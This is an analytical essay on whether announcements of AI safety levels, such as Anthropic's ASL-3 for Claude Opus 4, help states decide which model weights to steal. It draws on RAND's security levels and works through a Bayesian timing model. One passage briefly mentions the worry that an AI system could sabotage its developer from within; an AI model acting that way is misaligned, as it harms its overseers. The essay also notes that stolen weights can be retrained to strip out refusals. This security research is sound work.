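# Do public AI safety-level announcements tell state attackers which model to steal?

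## AI safety levels, capability thresholds and the theft of model weights

An AI safety level is a named set of protections that a developer applies to an AI model once the model's abilities are dangerous enough to require them. The best-known scheme belongs to Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, which numbers its levels ASL-2, ASL-3 and so on (for "AI Safety Level"). In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it was activating ASL-3 for a new model, Claude Opus 4. Customers, regulators and critics can hold a company to such an announcement. Foreign intelligence services can read it too, and according to one argument, this helps a state that gets few chances to break into an AI company choose which generation of models to target.

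### What a thief would take

A large language model is essentially a long list of numbers, called the model weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program that uses them gives useful answers. Anyone with a copy of the trained weights and enough suitable chips can run the model without the company that trained it.

The standard study of how to protect a model's weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by RAND, a non-profit American research organisation. RAND concentrated on weights because they contain the results of all the expensive parts of building a model, which are the computing power, the training data and the improvements in method. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a copied model would cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Besides the weights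 and chips, a thief needs only the architecture, the layout into which the weights fit, and might be able to work that out from the weights. The dollar figures are old now, but a copy is still worth stealing because training a model costs far more than running one.

A thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. Some of these, such as filters that screen questions and answers, run on the developer's computers and are not stolen with the model. Others are refusals trained into the weights, which the thief can remove. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) explains that cheap retraining methods can strip out these refusals and leave the model's abilities intact, and that researchers had found no safety training that withstands them. For a state, the time saved may matter more than escaping the safeguards. Adversaries who stole the weights of a leading model could erase years of technological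 advantage, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field.

Weights are easier to guard than most secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that a company's know-how sits in source code, documents and people's heads, and that a short conversation can give some of it away. The weights of a leading model are a single artifact that takes up terabytes, so a thief has to move a great deal of data without anyone noticing. If a company capped the connection out of its weight store at 10 megabits per second, one terabyte (8 trillion bits) would take a little over nine days to transfer. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought such caps were an excellent defence, while others thought they were ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use.

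### Theft and distillation

A rival can also acquire a model's abilities without stealing its weights. In distillation, a company puts many questions to someone else's model and trains its own model to give similar answers. Three US agencies (the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA) say that China-based AI companies are doing this to American models, according to a September report by Townsend (2026), *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*. Anthropic made a similar accusation that week, according to CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* put the number of training queries tied to the Chinese company Alibaba at 151 million.

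It is harder to say how much the copiers gain. In August 2026, Transformer's *America’s sloppiness could boost China’s AI race* described research on reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before it answers. The researchers had evidence that Chinese companies used traces from American models to improve two of their own, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, but called the results "suggestive but inconclusive".

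In distillation, a rival trains an imitation of the model using only what the developer's service shows it, and the developer can spot the traffic and close the accounts. Theft gives the rival the model itself, including abilities that the developer withholds from customers, and can happen before any customer has seen the model.

Timing also matters far more for theft than for distillation. A company that distils can start again with each new release. A stolen copy doesn't improve while the victim trains a successor, and the attacker needs another way in to steal the new model. The argument about announcements therefore concerns theft. News coverage can confuse the two, and RAND itself lists distillation among the attacks that companies should guard against when they protect their weights.

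### Thresholds and safeguard levels

Developers use an if-then rule, written in advance, to decide how much protection a model needs. The "if" is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer says a model needs stronger protection. A typical threshold is the ability to give a non-expert real help in making a biological weapon. The "then" is a safeguard level, the set of protections that any model past the threshold must have.

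The developer tests a new model on tasks that the dangerous activity would require. If the model does badly enough, the developer keeps the current safeguard level. If the model clearly has the ability, the developer applies the higher level. Sometimes the result falls in between, and the developer can no longer show that the model lacks the ability. A cautious developer then treats the model as though it had crossed the threshold, as Anthropic did when it activated ASL-3. An activation announcement, the public statement that a particular model now has the higher level of protection, can therefore mean either that the model has the dangerous ability or only that the developer can't rule it out.

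At least 12 companies had published frameworks of this kind by late 2025, more than double the number a year before, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The companies write these rules themselves and can change them. Anthropic weakened its commitments in 2026 and cited competitive pressure, as Transformer noted.

A safeguard level usually covers both misuse of the model and theft of its weights. Developers limit misuse by people using their service by training the model to refuse certain requests, blocking dangerous answers with filters and shutting down abusive accounts. They protect against theft with ordinary security measures such as encryption, guarded data centres and tight limits on which employees can reach the weights.

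Misuse protections don't stop someone who has stolen the model, so developers strengthen security and misuse protections together. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* quotes an early version of Anthropic's policy, which required for ASL-3 that non-state attackers be unlikely to steal the weights and that states be unable to do so "without significant expense". A developer could meet that standard and still be vulnerable to a state willing to spend heavily.

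### RAND's five security levels

Phrases like "significant expense" are hard to check, and RAND wanted a firmer standard. After interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, its researchers listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. They estimated how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker and used these estimates to define five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

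| Level | Attack it should withstand | Who might mount it | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and better hackers firing at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professional attacks of moderate effort | Individual professionals, capable groups on low-priority work | Weights kept only on servers, with every copy monitored |
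| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Staff reach weights only through a restricted interface; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber powers | Intelligence agencies, state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | The same powers, on the handful of targets they want most | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use; eight layers |

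The same country can be the attacker in both of the last two rows. RAND estimated that the top cyber powers can each run more than a hundred standard operations a year, but give only a handful of targets top priority. A model's safety from such a state therefore depends partly on how badly the state wants it. If announcements do harm, they would do it by raising a model's priority as a target.

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the upper end of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that standard products and practices could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

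RAND's levels do not correspond to Anthropic's. Anthropic's ASL-3 is a set of protections triggered by how dangerous a model is, whereas RAND's SL3 describes the kind of attacker a company's defences could stop. Some companies refer to RAND's scale directly. Google DeepMind's framework recommends security at roughly SL2 to SL4, depending on the threshold, though AI Lab Watch, a blog critical of the companies, objects that these are only recommendations.

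### How well the companies guard their weights

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Reuters repeated the claim in The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* but said it could not verify it independently. Brianna Rosen, who once worked on the White House National Security Council and has since studied the two companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

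Anthropic disputes how the newspaper characterised the assessments. It says RAND made them without access to the company's internal systems, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. That is a fair objection to a precise rating, since an outsider may miss undisclosed defences. It does less to rebut the broader point, because Anthropic had already conceded much of it. By Faisal's account, a company risk report of August 2026 described sophisticated insiders, and states that use novel chains of zero-days (software flaws still unknown to the maker), as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. Anthropic added that no leading developer could stop these attackers. The dispute is therefore about whether the companies fully meet SL3, a standard for criminals and insiders. A capable state that made either company a priority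 would have a good chance of getting in.

Closing the gap would slow the people who build the models. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) lists Rosen's remedies, which include cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and giving fewer employees access to sensitive material. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies could do much more and that the government should require it.

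### The record of thefts

As of December 2025, there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. No confirmed case appears to have become public in the year since.

RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked permanently, and cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI's systems with the help of a rival's model, as CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported. Breaking into a company's systems falls far short of stealing its model weights, but a state would start with more people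 and better tools than Hacktron had. Hackers with suspected ties to China have breached sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use, according to a *New York Times* report that Reuters could not verify.

The absence of any known theft is weak evidence that nobody has tried, or even that nobody has succeeded. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a theft can go unnoticed. RAND noted that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Without a known theft to compare with the timing of an announcement, the case for or against announcing has to rest on indirect evidence. The questions are whether announcing a higher safeguard level helps a state choose when to steal and, if so, whether the benefits of the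 announcement justify that risk.

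## What Anthropic disclosed when it activated ASL-3

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic announced that it was putting Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, as Crouse reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (2025). Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, stayed at ASL-2. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, TIME published an article about the decision early, probably because of a time-zone mix-up, then took it down and put it back at about the time the models became available.

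Besides the announcement, Anthropic published a 25-page report on the new protections, a redacted assessment of its safeguards against misuse, and a system card describing the model's abilities, risks and test results. A new version of its policy had taken effect eight days earlier. Across these documents, Anthropic disclosed how valuable the model was, when the stronger protection began, what defences surrounded the weights, and which attackers it did not claim to stop.

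### The value of Opus 4

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required ASL-3 for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3 because Opus 4 showed "clearly superior performance" on key tests compared with the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7. Some of the outside experts who probed Opus 4 told Anthropic that its performance differed in kind from that of any model they had tested before. Sonnet 4 had also improved, but not enough to approach the ASL-3 threshold.

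The contrast between the two new models is the most useful part of the disclosure for an attacker. By moving only one to ASL-3, Anthropic showed which model worried it more, and its *System Card* (2025) gave the scores. If Anthropic had moved both, a reader could have concluded only that the company had become more careful.

| Test | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's published bar |
|---|---|---|---|
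| Planning trial: score with Claude's help, as a multiple of the score without it | 2.53 | 1.70 | Acceptable risk up to 2.8; significant added risk from 5 |
| Virology exercise 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | Below 0.50 rules ASL-3 out; above 0.80 rules it in |
| Virology exercise 2 | 0.72 | 0.635 | The same |
| Weapons questions on which the model beat experts | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 | More than 80% |

In the planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the others could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42%, and the Opus 4 group 63%. In the virology exercises, the model itself worked through long, multi-step tasks.

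An analyst who studied the scores would be less impressed than one who read only the summary. Opus 4's result in the planning trial was within the range Anthropic had called acceptable, the groups were small, and every participant made at least one critical error. The model cleared the upper bar on only one of the two virology exercises. On the weapons questions, it tied with Sonnet 4, and both did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the danger because Opus 4 had come so close to the threshold.

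Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-4, the next level up. It expected to require ASL-4 for a model that could substantially help a state's own weapons programme, and it judged Opus 4 far from that point. A government weapons laboratory could therefore take the documents as a sign that Opus 4 would be of little use to it.

Knowing which model was more valuable would mostly help a state already inside Anthropic's systems. An intruder with time to steal only one set of weights would know to take Opus 4 over Sonnet 4. But that intruder would hardly need the safety level to choose, since Anthropic also described Opus 4 as the stronger model in general.

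### The timing

Every earlier Claude model had launched under ASL-2, so the announcement divided Anthropic's models into an older group and a better-protected group that began with Opus 4. An attentive reader would have expected this, because Anthropic had published an outline of its planned ASL-3 protections in October 2024 and acknowledged when it launched Sonnet 3.7 that models in the near future might need them. Anthropic explained in May that, after the Sonnet 3.7 launch, it had decided to apply the protections to its "next, most advanced model" whether or not it had established a need.

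The announcement also came late from a thief's point of view, because the weights of Opus 4 existed before 22 May. Anthropic had tested versions of the model throughout its training. Under its policy, Anthropic released summaries of its assessments when it deployed a model. If it did not deploy a model publicly, it expected to share the details with a US government body instead. Outsiders could therefore learn from an activation announcement when a protected model went on sale, but not whether Anthropic had a stronger unreleased model.

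A service that started planning a break-in on 22 May might not have finished before Anthropic had a better model. The announcement would matter more to a service that already had a way in and was deciding when to use it. That service would want to know what was coming next, and the policy was more informative about this than the announcement. It gave a rough schedule for the full tests that could lead to a new safeguard level. Anthropic would run them after a fourfold rise in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in method, or after six months of accumulated refinements.

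The policy also required at least ASL-4 security, which would protect the weights against theft by states, once a model could compress roughly two years of average AI progress into one. Perrigo reported in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that in May 2025 the company still judged itself vulnerable to state attackers and aimed to fix this by the time it needed ASL-4. A patient attacker could infer from these statements that models would keep getting more valuable for as long as ASL-3 lasted, and that the best time to steal one would be shortly before ASL-4 arrived.

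That inference assumes the company would keep to its plan. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, so an attacker who had based a schedule on the 2025 version would have needed a new schedule.

### A precautionary step

In May 2025, Anthropic said that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold that requires ASL-3, that it was still testing, and that it might remove the protections if they proved unnecessary. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Perrigo, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". Anthropic had allowed for this in its policy, expecting that there might be a substantial period when a model was not demonstrably close to a threshold but the company still could not rule out the risk.

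The ASL-3 label by itself was poor evidence that Opus 4 was dangerous, partly because Anthropic chose to protect its next top model before it had established that the model needed the protection. Opus 4 might have received ASL-3 even with mediocre scores, just because it was the company's most advanced model. A reader would have learned more from the accompanying comparison with earlier models, the scores and Kaplan's interview. Kaplan said that someone could try to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". Someone who read only the interview would probably have come away more alarmed than someone who read the system card.

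Even a weak signal can be useful to a thief, who needs only a good reason to prefer one model to the others, not proof that it is dangerous. An attacker who wanted a definite statement that a model had crossed a threshold could wait a long time. Anthropic later wrote that fixed capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In some cases its models had clearly approached a threshold without clearly passing it, and it had applied the safeguards as a precaution.

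### The defences around the weights

Anthropic listed six stages or routes of attack that it had considered:

- compromise of employees' laptops and phones
- tampering with software or services from suppliers
- physical break-ins and coercion of staff
- attacks on cloud systems
- expansion of limited access into wider access
- removal of the data itself.

It had introduced more than 100 new controls against these attacks, and it described some of them.

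An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person to approve the request at the time. The permission then expires. Company devices run only software on an approved list (allowlisting). Changes to sensitive code need extra review and a cryptographic signature, and Claude helps check the routine ones. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It sets traps called honeypots for intruders who reach those systems, and its October 2024 outline mentioned fake model weights among them. In May 2025, 5.2% of the company's employees worked in security or related roles, within the 5% to 10% range given in its policy.

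Most of this would be familiar to a professional. Anthropic said that many of the controls followed the practice of other security-conscious organisations, and it regarded only the limits on outbound data as unusual. Much of the list had been public since October 2024. The report also omits the details an intruder would most want: the figure for the outbound limit, the names of security products and a map of the systems that hold the weights. Without knowing the limit, nobody outside can work out how long a theft would take. Publicity about the honeypots might even hinder a thief, who would have to wonder whether the stolen file was real.

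Anthropic's admissions of weakness were more useful to an attacker. It called the outbound limits "preliminary" and said it expected them, over time, to make undetected theft very difficult. It credited allowlisting and its detection software with blocking "less sophisticated malware", but a state would use more sophisticated malware. Its planned improvements began with reducing the exceptions and bypasses to its own controls. An attacker could infer that the defences would be tighter in a year and that it would do better to act soon. But it would still have to find the exceptions itself, and the information became less useful as Anthropic made the improvements.

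### The attackers out of scope

Under Anthropic's policy, the ASL-3 security standard was meant to give strong protection against activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, employees without access to the weights, and state programmes that attack broadly with familiar techniques. It did not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for instance with novel methods or by recruiting an insider. It also excluded about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state.

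A state attacker learns from this that Anthropic does not promise to keep it out. The attacker would still face all the controls, but Anthropic did not claim they would be enough. This was not very surprising after RAND's 2024 warning about determined states, but a developer's statement about its own systems is better evidence than a general remark about the industry.

Anthropic excluded targeted state attacks because it expected its testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase those attackers' ability to do harm. This argument is fair for biological weapons, since a state can hire its own experts, but it does not address a state that steals a model to catch up in AI. The policy required protection against such theft only at the higher threshold, for models that dramatically speed up AI progress.

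On 14 May, eight days before the launch, Anthropic revised its policy to exclude more insiders from the attackers in scope. The previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders, which it defined as employees who have continuing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic still promised robust controls against all other insiders, whom it called basic insiders. The main text continued to list "internal employees" among the attackers in scope, and a footnote made the exception for those who could reach the weights.

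Anthropic justified the change separately for each of the two dangers that could trigger ASL-3 security. With weapons, it was worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which it thought was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that reliably defeats the safeguards) than through theft. The relatively few employees who might be able to steal the weights did not change that risk much. With models that could do all the work of a junior AI researcher, Anthropic was mainly worried that an AI system might sabotage the company from within, which does not require stealing the weights. Anthropic called the change a "minor revision", though critics pointed out that nobody outside the company knew how many employees it covered.

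The new definition gives an intelligence service little help in choosing whom to recruit. It covers employees who can ask for access to the weights, but it identifies none of them, and any competent service would already have known to target them. Two-party authorization constrains these employees most directly, because a second person must approve each request. Anthropic therefore had a control aimed at sophisticated insiders but did not promise that it would stop them. The published documents do not show whether the defences changed on 14 May or only Anthropic's promise.

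### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic did not describe the weapons scenarios it had prioritised, because it did not want to make attempts more likely. It also kept its list of specific weapons-related abilities of concern private, but planned to share it with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The system card omitted some test thresholds and results. It contained no results on nuclear and radiological risks, which Anthropic assesses with the US National Nuclear Security Administration.

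Anthropic published a redacted version of its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which deals mainly with misuse. The internal version has more detail on company secrets, unfinished analyses and matters that could help attackers. Anthropic also withheld its documentation of how the misuse safeguards work when a model runs on another company's systems. The public version covers the theft of model weights, both by someone who wants a private copy without safeguards and by someone who would spread such a copy widely. Anthropic thought that theft would be very challenging for "the vast majority of attackers", which does not rule out theft by the most capable states.

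These omissions hinder someone who wants to build a weapon or find a gap in the defences. They do little to stop a state from identifying which model to steal, because Anthropic could not announce the activation without revealing that Opus 4 had ASL-3 protections and Sonnet 4 did not.

### Choosing a model and getting in

The argument that announcements guide thieves depends on what the announcements reveal about value and timing. Anthropic's documents gave a state some help in choosing which model generation to steal, because they singled out Opus 4, dated the start of ASL-3 to its release and described what would come after.

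The information about defences and limits could help an attacker get in, which is a separate issue from which model to steal. It might persuade a state that Anthropic is an easier target than some other company, or help the state plan the theft. It is much less useful for choosing which generation of models to steal, because all of them had the same weakness. ASL-2 had aimed to stop only opportunistic thieves, so Anthropic had never promised to keep out a state that targeted it. If anything, the new controls made Opus 4 harder to steal than the models before it.

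A company can tell the public that it has strengthened its defences without giving figures or describing weaknesses. It is much harder to hide which model the stronger protection covers, because outsiders need to know that to check whether the company is following its policy.

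## How an announcement could change a state attacker's decision

Anthropic gave foreign intelligence services a reason to rank Opus 4 above the other Claude models as a target when it moved only that model to ASL-3. The announcement does harm only if one of them then steals something it would otherwise have left alone.

The closest published version of this argument found in a search concerns Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but held back from general release. According to techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* (2026), published after a breach, Anthropic hyped Mythos as too dangerous for the public and so "turned it into an obvious target". Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private Discord chat had got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked as a contractor for Anthropic, and the group used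 leaked information about the company's past practices to guess where to find the model. The publicity may well have attracted them. But they were using the model, not copying its weights, and nothing suggests that they were saving scarce access for the right moment.

Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* includes a similar remark, that the incentives to steal Anthropic's weights "just went up significantly" with Mythos. The remark is about the model's abilities, which would have made Mythos just as worth stealing if Anthropic had kept it secret, although fewer thieves would have known about it.

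### The argument in six premises

Neither remark connects an announcement, step by step, to an additional theft by a state. The search found no published version that does, so these premises are a reconstruction:

1. A state has a way into an AI company that it will probably lose once it uses it.
2. One generation of models, the decisive generation, would be worth far more to the state than any other.
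3. The state is unsure which generation that is.
4. The company is more likely to make an activation announcement about a decisive model than about another model.
5. The state sees the announcement, becomes more confident that this is the decisive model, and steals it when it would otherwise have waited.
6. The theft does more harm than whatever the state would have done without the announcement.

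The argument assumes that a state can't return to steal models as often as it likes, and that it values some generations of models more than others. If it could return freely, it would not have to choose between generations, and if it valued them all equally, it could take the current one.

### Access that may work only once

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional scenario in which China faces this choice. In mid-2026, Chinese intelligence believes it can steal the weights of the leading American model, Agent-1, but perhaps only once, because the company will notice and tighten its security. China's leaders decide to wait for a better model, although they might not be able to steal it by the time it exists. In early 2027 the company trains Agent-2, which can triple the pace of its research on algorithms, whereas Agent-1 would have sped up China's research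 by nearly half. Chinese agents steal Agent-2 in February. Russia tries at about the same time and fails, partly because it has waited too long.

The scenario includes the first three premises but not the fourth. The company never releases Agent-2 or tells the public what it can do. China learns of its importance from spies who have been inside the company for years. A scenario is not evidence of how states behave, but this one raises a problem for the argument. A state with enough access to steal the weights may also have enough access to find out which weights to steal.

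*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models the same choice mathematically. An attacker has a means of entry, such as an unknown software flaw or an insider. Each year the attacker sees how much is at stake and decides whether to use it. The "stealth" of the means of entry is the probability that it will still work next year if the attacker uses it now, and its "persistence" is the probability that it will still work next year if the attacker doesn't.

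They illustrated the model with a die roll that sets the stakes each year, from 1 to 6. A gain next year is worth 90% of the same gain today. Suppose the access has a persistence of 0.8 and a stealth of 0.4. The best policy is to act on a roll of 3 or more, which makes the access worth 5.77. Acting now cuts the chance of still having the access next year from 0.8 to 0.4. Multiplying that difference of 0.4 by 0.9 and by 5.77 gives about 2.1, so the attacker should act only when the stakes are higher than that. With a persistence of 1 and a stealth of 0.5, it should wait for a 4 or more. If the access will almost certainly disappear anyway, it should act at once, whatever the roll.

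Axelrod and Iliev concluded that waiting is worthwhile when using the access is likely to destroy it, when unused access lasts, and when the stakes are usually modest but occasionally enormous. The first two premises describe such a case, provided the access lasts while unused. If the stakes never change, the attacker should strike as soon and as often as it can, and an announcement would not help it.

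Axelrod and Iliev cited mixed evidence on how long access lasts. Other people independently rediscovered only about 3% to 5% of the flaws found in the Chrome and Firefox browsers over three years, so a flaw can stay secret for a long time. But the average attack using an unknown flaw lasted 312 days, which suggests that an attacker does not always lose its access by using it. They also noted that targets often discovered the Chinese army's hacking, but it continued because many targets had poor defences. A state that can keep its access after being discovered could steal one model after another. The premise that using access means losing it is more plausible for weights than for ordinary espionage, since moving terabytes out of a guarded system is more conspicuous than reading someone's email.

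Paulson and Griffin's *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict* proposes an alternative model with fewer hard-to-measure quantities. Measurement is a serious problem in the case of AI companies, because outsiders don't know whether a state has access to a particular company, let alone how long that access would last.

In Axelrod and Iliev's model, the attacker always knows the current stakes and is uncertain only about the future. The third premise drops that assumption. A state attacker considering a new AI model has to guess whether it is the decisive one, and any information that improves the guess can change the attacker's decision.

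### Unintended signals

*Operations Security* (2012), a US military manual, defines "indicators" as detectable actions and public information that an adversary can piece together to learn something important. Operations security is the practice of keeping adversaries from working out one's plans and abilities. The U.S. Navy's *OPSEC Terms* gives the example of people who let newspapers pile up on the porch and unintentionally inform burglars that the house is empty.

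Protective measures can also be indicators. The manual warns that camouflaging a previously unprotected facility can reveal preparations for military action. *OPSEC Indicators*, an older American list, includes "unusual or visible security" around a development project because it highlights the project's significance. An AI company does something similar when it puts one of its models under stronger protection and announces it.

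Here, a signal is anything an attacker can observe that is more likely if a model is valuable than if it is not. It is unintended if whoever produced it had another aim, such as protecting the model or showing that the company was following its own policy. How much the attacker learns depends on how much more likely the company is to announce stronger protection for a valuable model than for an ordinary one, regardless of why it does so. If the company would announce stronger protection for any new flagship, the attacker learns very little.

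In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) described another way publicity can help an enemy, which he called an attention hazard. An adversary has to search through countless ways to do harm to find the best one. Defenders who draw attention to a few especially potent possibilities shorten that search, even if every fact they mention is already public. For example, if defenders talk mostly about viral attacks, an adversary may infer that viruses are a more promising weapon than explosives or chemicals.

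An announcement can act as a signal, which changes how likely an attacker thinks it is that a model is valuable, or as an attention hazard, which changes whether the attacker considers the model at all. Attention should matter less to an intelligence service that already follows every new model than to a casual hacker. It might still matter higher up in a government, where an official who wants a model on the short list of top targets might show leaders the company's own warning about it.

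Secrecy carries a similar risk. Bostrom pointed out that an adversary who discovers that something is being hidden may infer that it is valuable. He mentioned *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A company that quietly gave one model extra protection could draw a spy's attention to it in the same way.

According to *Operations Security*, an indicator does damage only if the adversary can collect it, interpret it correctly and act in time. Anyone can collect a public announcement. Interpreting it correctly depends on the fourth premise, that companies announce more often for decisive models. Acting in time is realistic mainly for a state that already has a way into the company, which is why the first premise is that the attacker has one.

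### A worked example

Suppose a company makes an activation announcement with probability 0.9 if its new model is the decisive one, and 0.3 otherwise. The announcement is then three times as likely for the decisive model, so its likelihood ratio is 3. All numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates for any real company or state.

The state must choose between stealing the model now and keeping its access for later. Let p be the state's estimate of the probability that this is the decisive model, and let s be the chance that a theft would succeed. For simplicity, suppose that stealing any other model is worth nothing, that an attempt uses up the access whether or not it succeeds, and that keeping the access is worth a quarter as much as having the decisive model. Theft is then the better choice when p × s is greater than 0.25. If s is 0.5, theft is better only when p is above 0.5.

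Suppose the state initially thinks there is a 0.30 chance that the new model is decisive. In 100 such situations, the model would be decisive in 30, and the company would announce in 27 of those. It would also announce in 21 of the other 70. Of the 48 announcements, 27 would concern a decisive model, so the state should raise its estimate to 27 ÷ 48, or 0.56. That is above 0.5, so a state that would have waited now steals the model.

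| Estimate before the announcement | Estimate after it | Without the announcement | With the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.43 | Waits | Waits |
| 0.30 | 0.56 | Waits | Steals |
| 0.60 | 0.82 | Steals | Steals |

The announcement changes the decision only for states that start between 0.25 and 0.5, which already think the model has a fair chance of being decisive but are not confident enough to act. A state that starts at 0.20 becomes much more interested but still waits, and one that starts at 0.60 would have stolen the model anyway.

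The more selective the company is about announcing, the wider that range. If it announced with probability 0.6 for ordinary models instead of 0.3, the likelihood ratio would be 1.5, and only states that started between 0.4 and 0.5 would change their minds. If it announced with probability 0.1 for ordinary models, the ratio would be 9, and the range would run from 0.1 to 0.5. A precautionary activation like that of Opus 4 would tend to have a lower ratio than one made only after proof.

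### What an attacker learns from silence

If a company reliably announces when it activates a higher safeguard level, an attacker can also learn from its silence. The state that starts with a 0.60 estimate that the model is decisive would have attacked. In 100 such situations, 60 models would be decisive, and the company would stay silent about 6 of them and about 28 of the other 40. The model would be decisive in only 6 of those 34 silent cases, so the state lowers its estimate to 0.18 and waits.

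In the short run, this is good for the company because it prevents a theft. But in 28 of the 34 cases, the state would have used up its access stealing the wrong model, and it now still has that access when the next generation arrives.

With these numbers, silence makes a state hold back if its starting estimate is between 0.5 and 0.875. The company's practice of announcing therefore influences more states than any single announcement does, since it affects those with starting estimates from 0.25 to 0.875. A state can learn nothing from silence if the company never makes such announcements. The military has the same problem with radio traffic. *OPSEC Indicators* lists both a sudden surge of messages and a sudden radio silence before an operation, because either can catch an adversary's attention unless the adversary is used to it.

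Anthropic told the public that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need ASL-3 but that later models might. A state that had one chance to steal a Claude model, and wanted the abilities that ASL-3 covers, could have taken this as a reason to wait.

### When security improves as well

So far only p has changed. But a company that activates a higher safeguard level also strengthens its defences, which should lower s. For the state whose p rose from 0.30 to 0.56, theft is no longer worthwhile if s falls from 0.5 to below about 0.44, so even a modest improvement in security could cancel the effect of the announcement.

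The company might have to do more to deter other states. A state that started at 0.45 would reach 0.71 after the announcement, and the company would have to reduce s to below about 0.35 to make it wait.

ASL-3 probably does not lower a state's chances that far, because Anthropic did not design it to stop a state that specifically targets the company. The new controls would still hinder a state, and they might close the route it had been saving. But if that route was an employee with approved access to the weights, s might hardly change.

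The announcement also can't simply be credited with the better security, because a company could strengthen its defences without announcing anything. The fair comparison is between the same defences with and without publicity. Suppose the defences lower s to 0.4 in both cases. Theft is then worthwhile only when p is above 0.625, and an announcement changes the decision of states that start between about 0.36 and 0.625. The state at 0.30 would no longer attack, even after an announcement. But a state at 0.40, which would have waited if the company had said nothing, raises its p to 0.67 and attacks.

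Better security therefore moves the range upwards but doesn't eliminate it until s falls to 0.25. At that point theft is not worthwhile even for a state that is certain it has found the decisive model, so the company's announcement would not change the state's decision. This assumes that the state knows how good the defences are. If it doesn't, publicity about them could also change its estimate of s, which could deter or attract it.

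### The general formula

Let a be the probability of an announcement if the model is decisive and b the probability if it is not. A state that starts with the estimate p should revise it after an announcement to

p₁ = (p × a) ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

After silence, the same formula applies with 1 − a in place of a and 1 − b in place of b.

Let k be the value of keeping the access, as a fraction of the value of the decisive model. In the example k was 0.25. Theft pays when p₁ × s > k, so the state needs an estimate above t = k ÷ s. If L is the likelihood ratio, a ÷ b, an announcement turns waiting into theft when

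t ÷ (t + L × (1 − t)) < p < t

With t = 0.5 and L = 3, this gives the range from 0.25 to 0.5.

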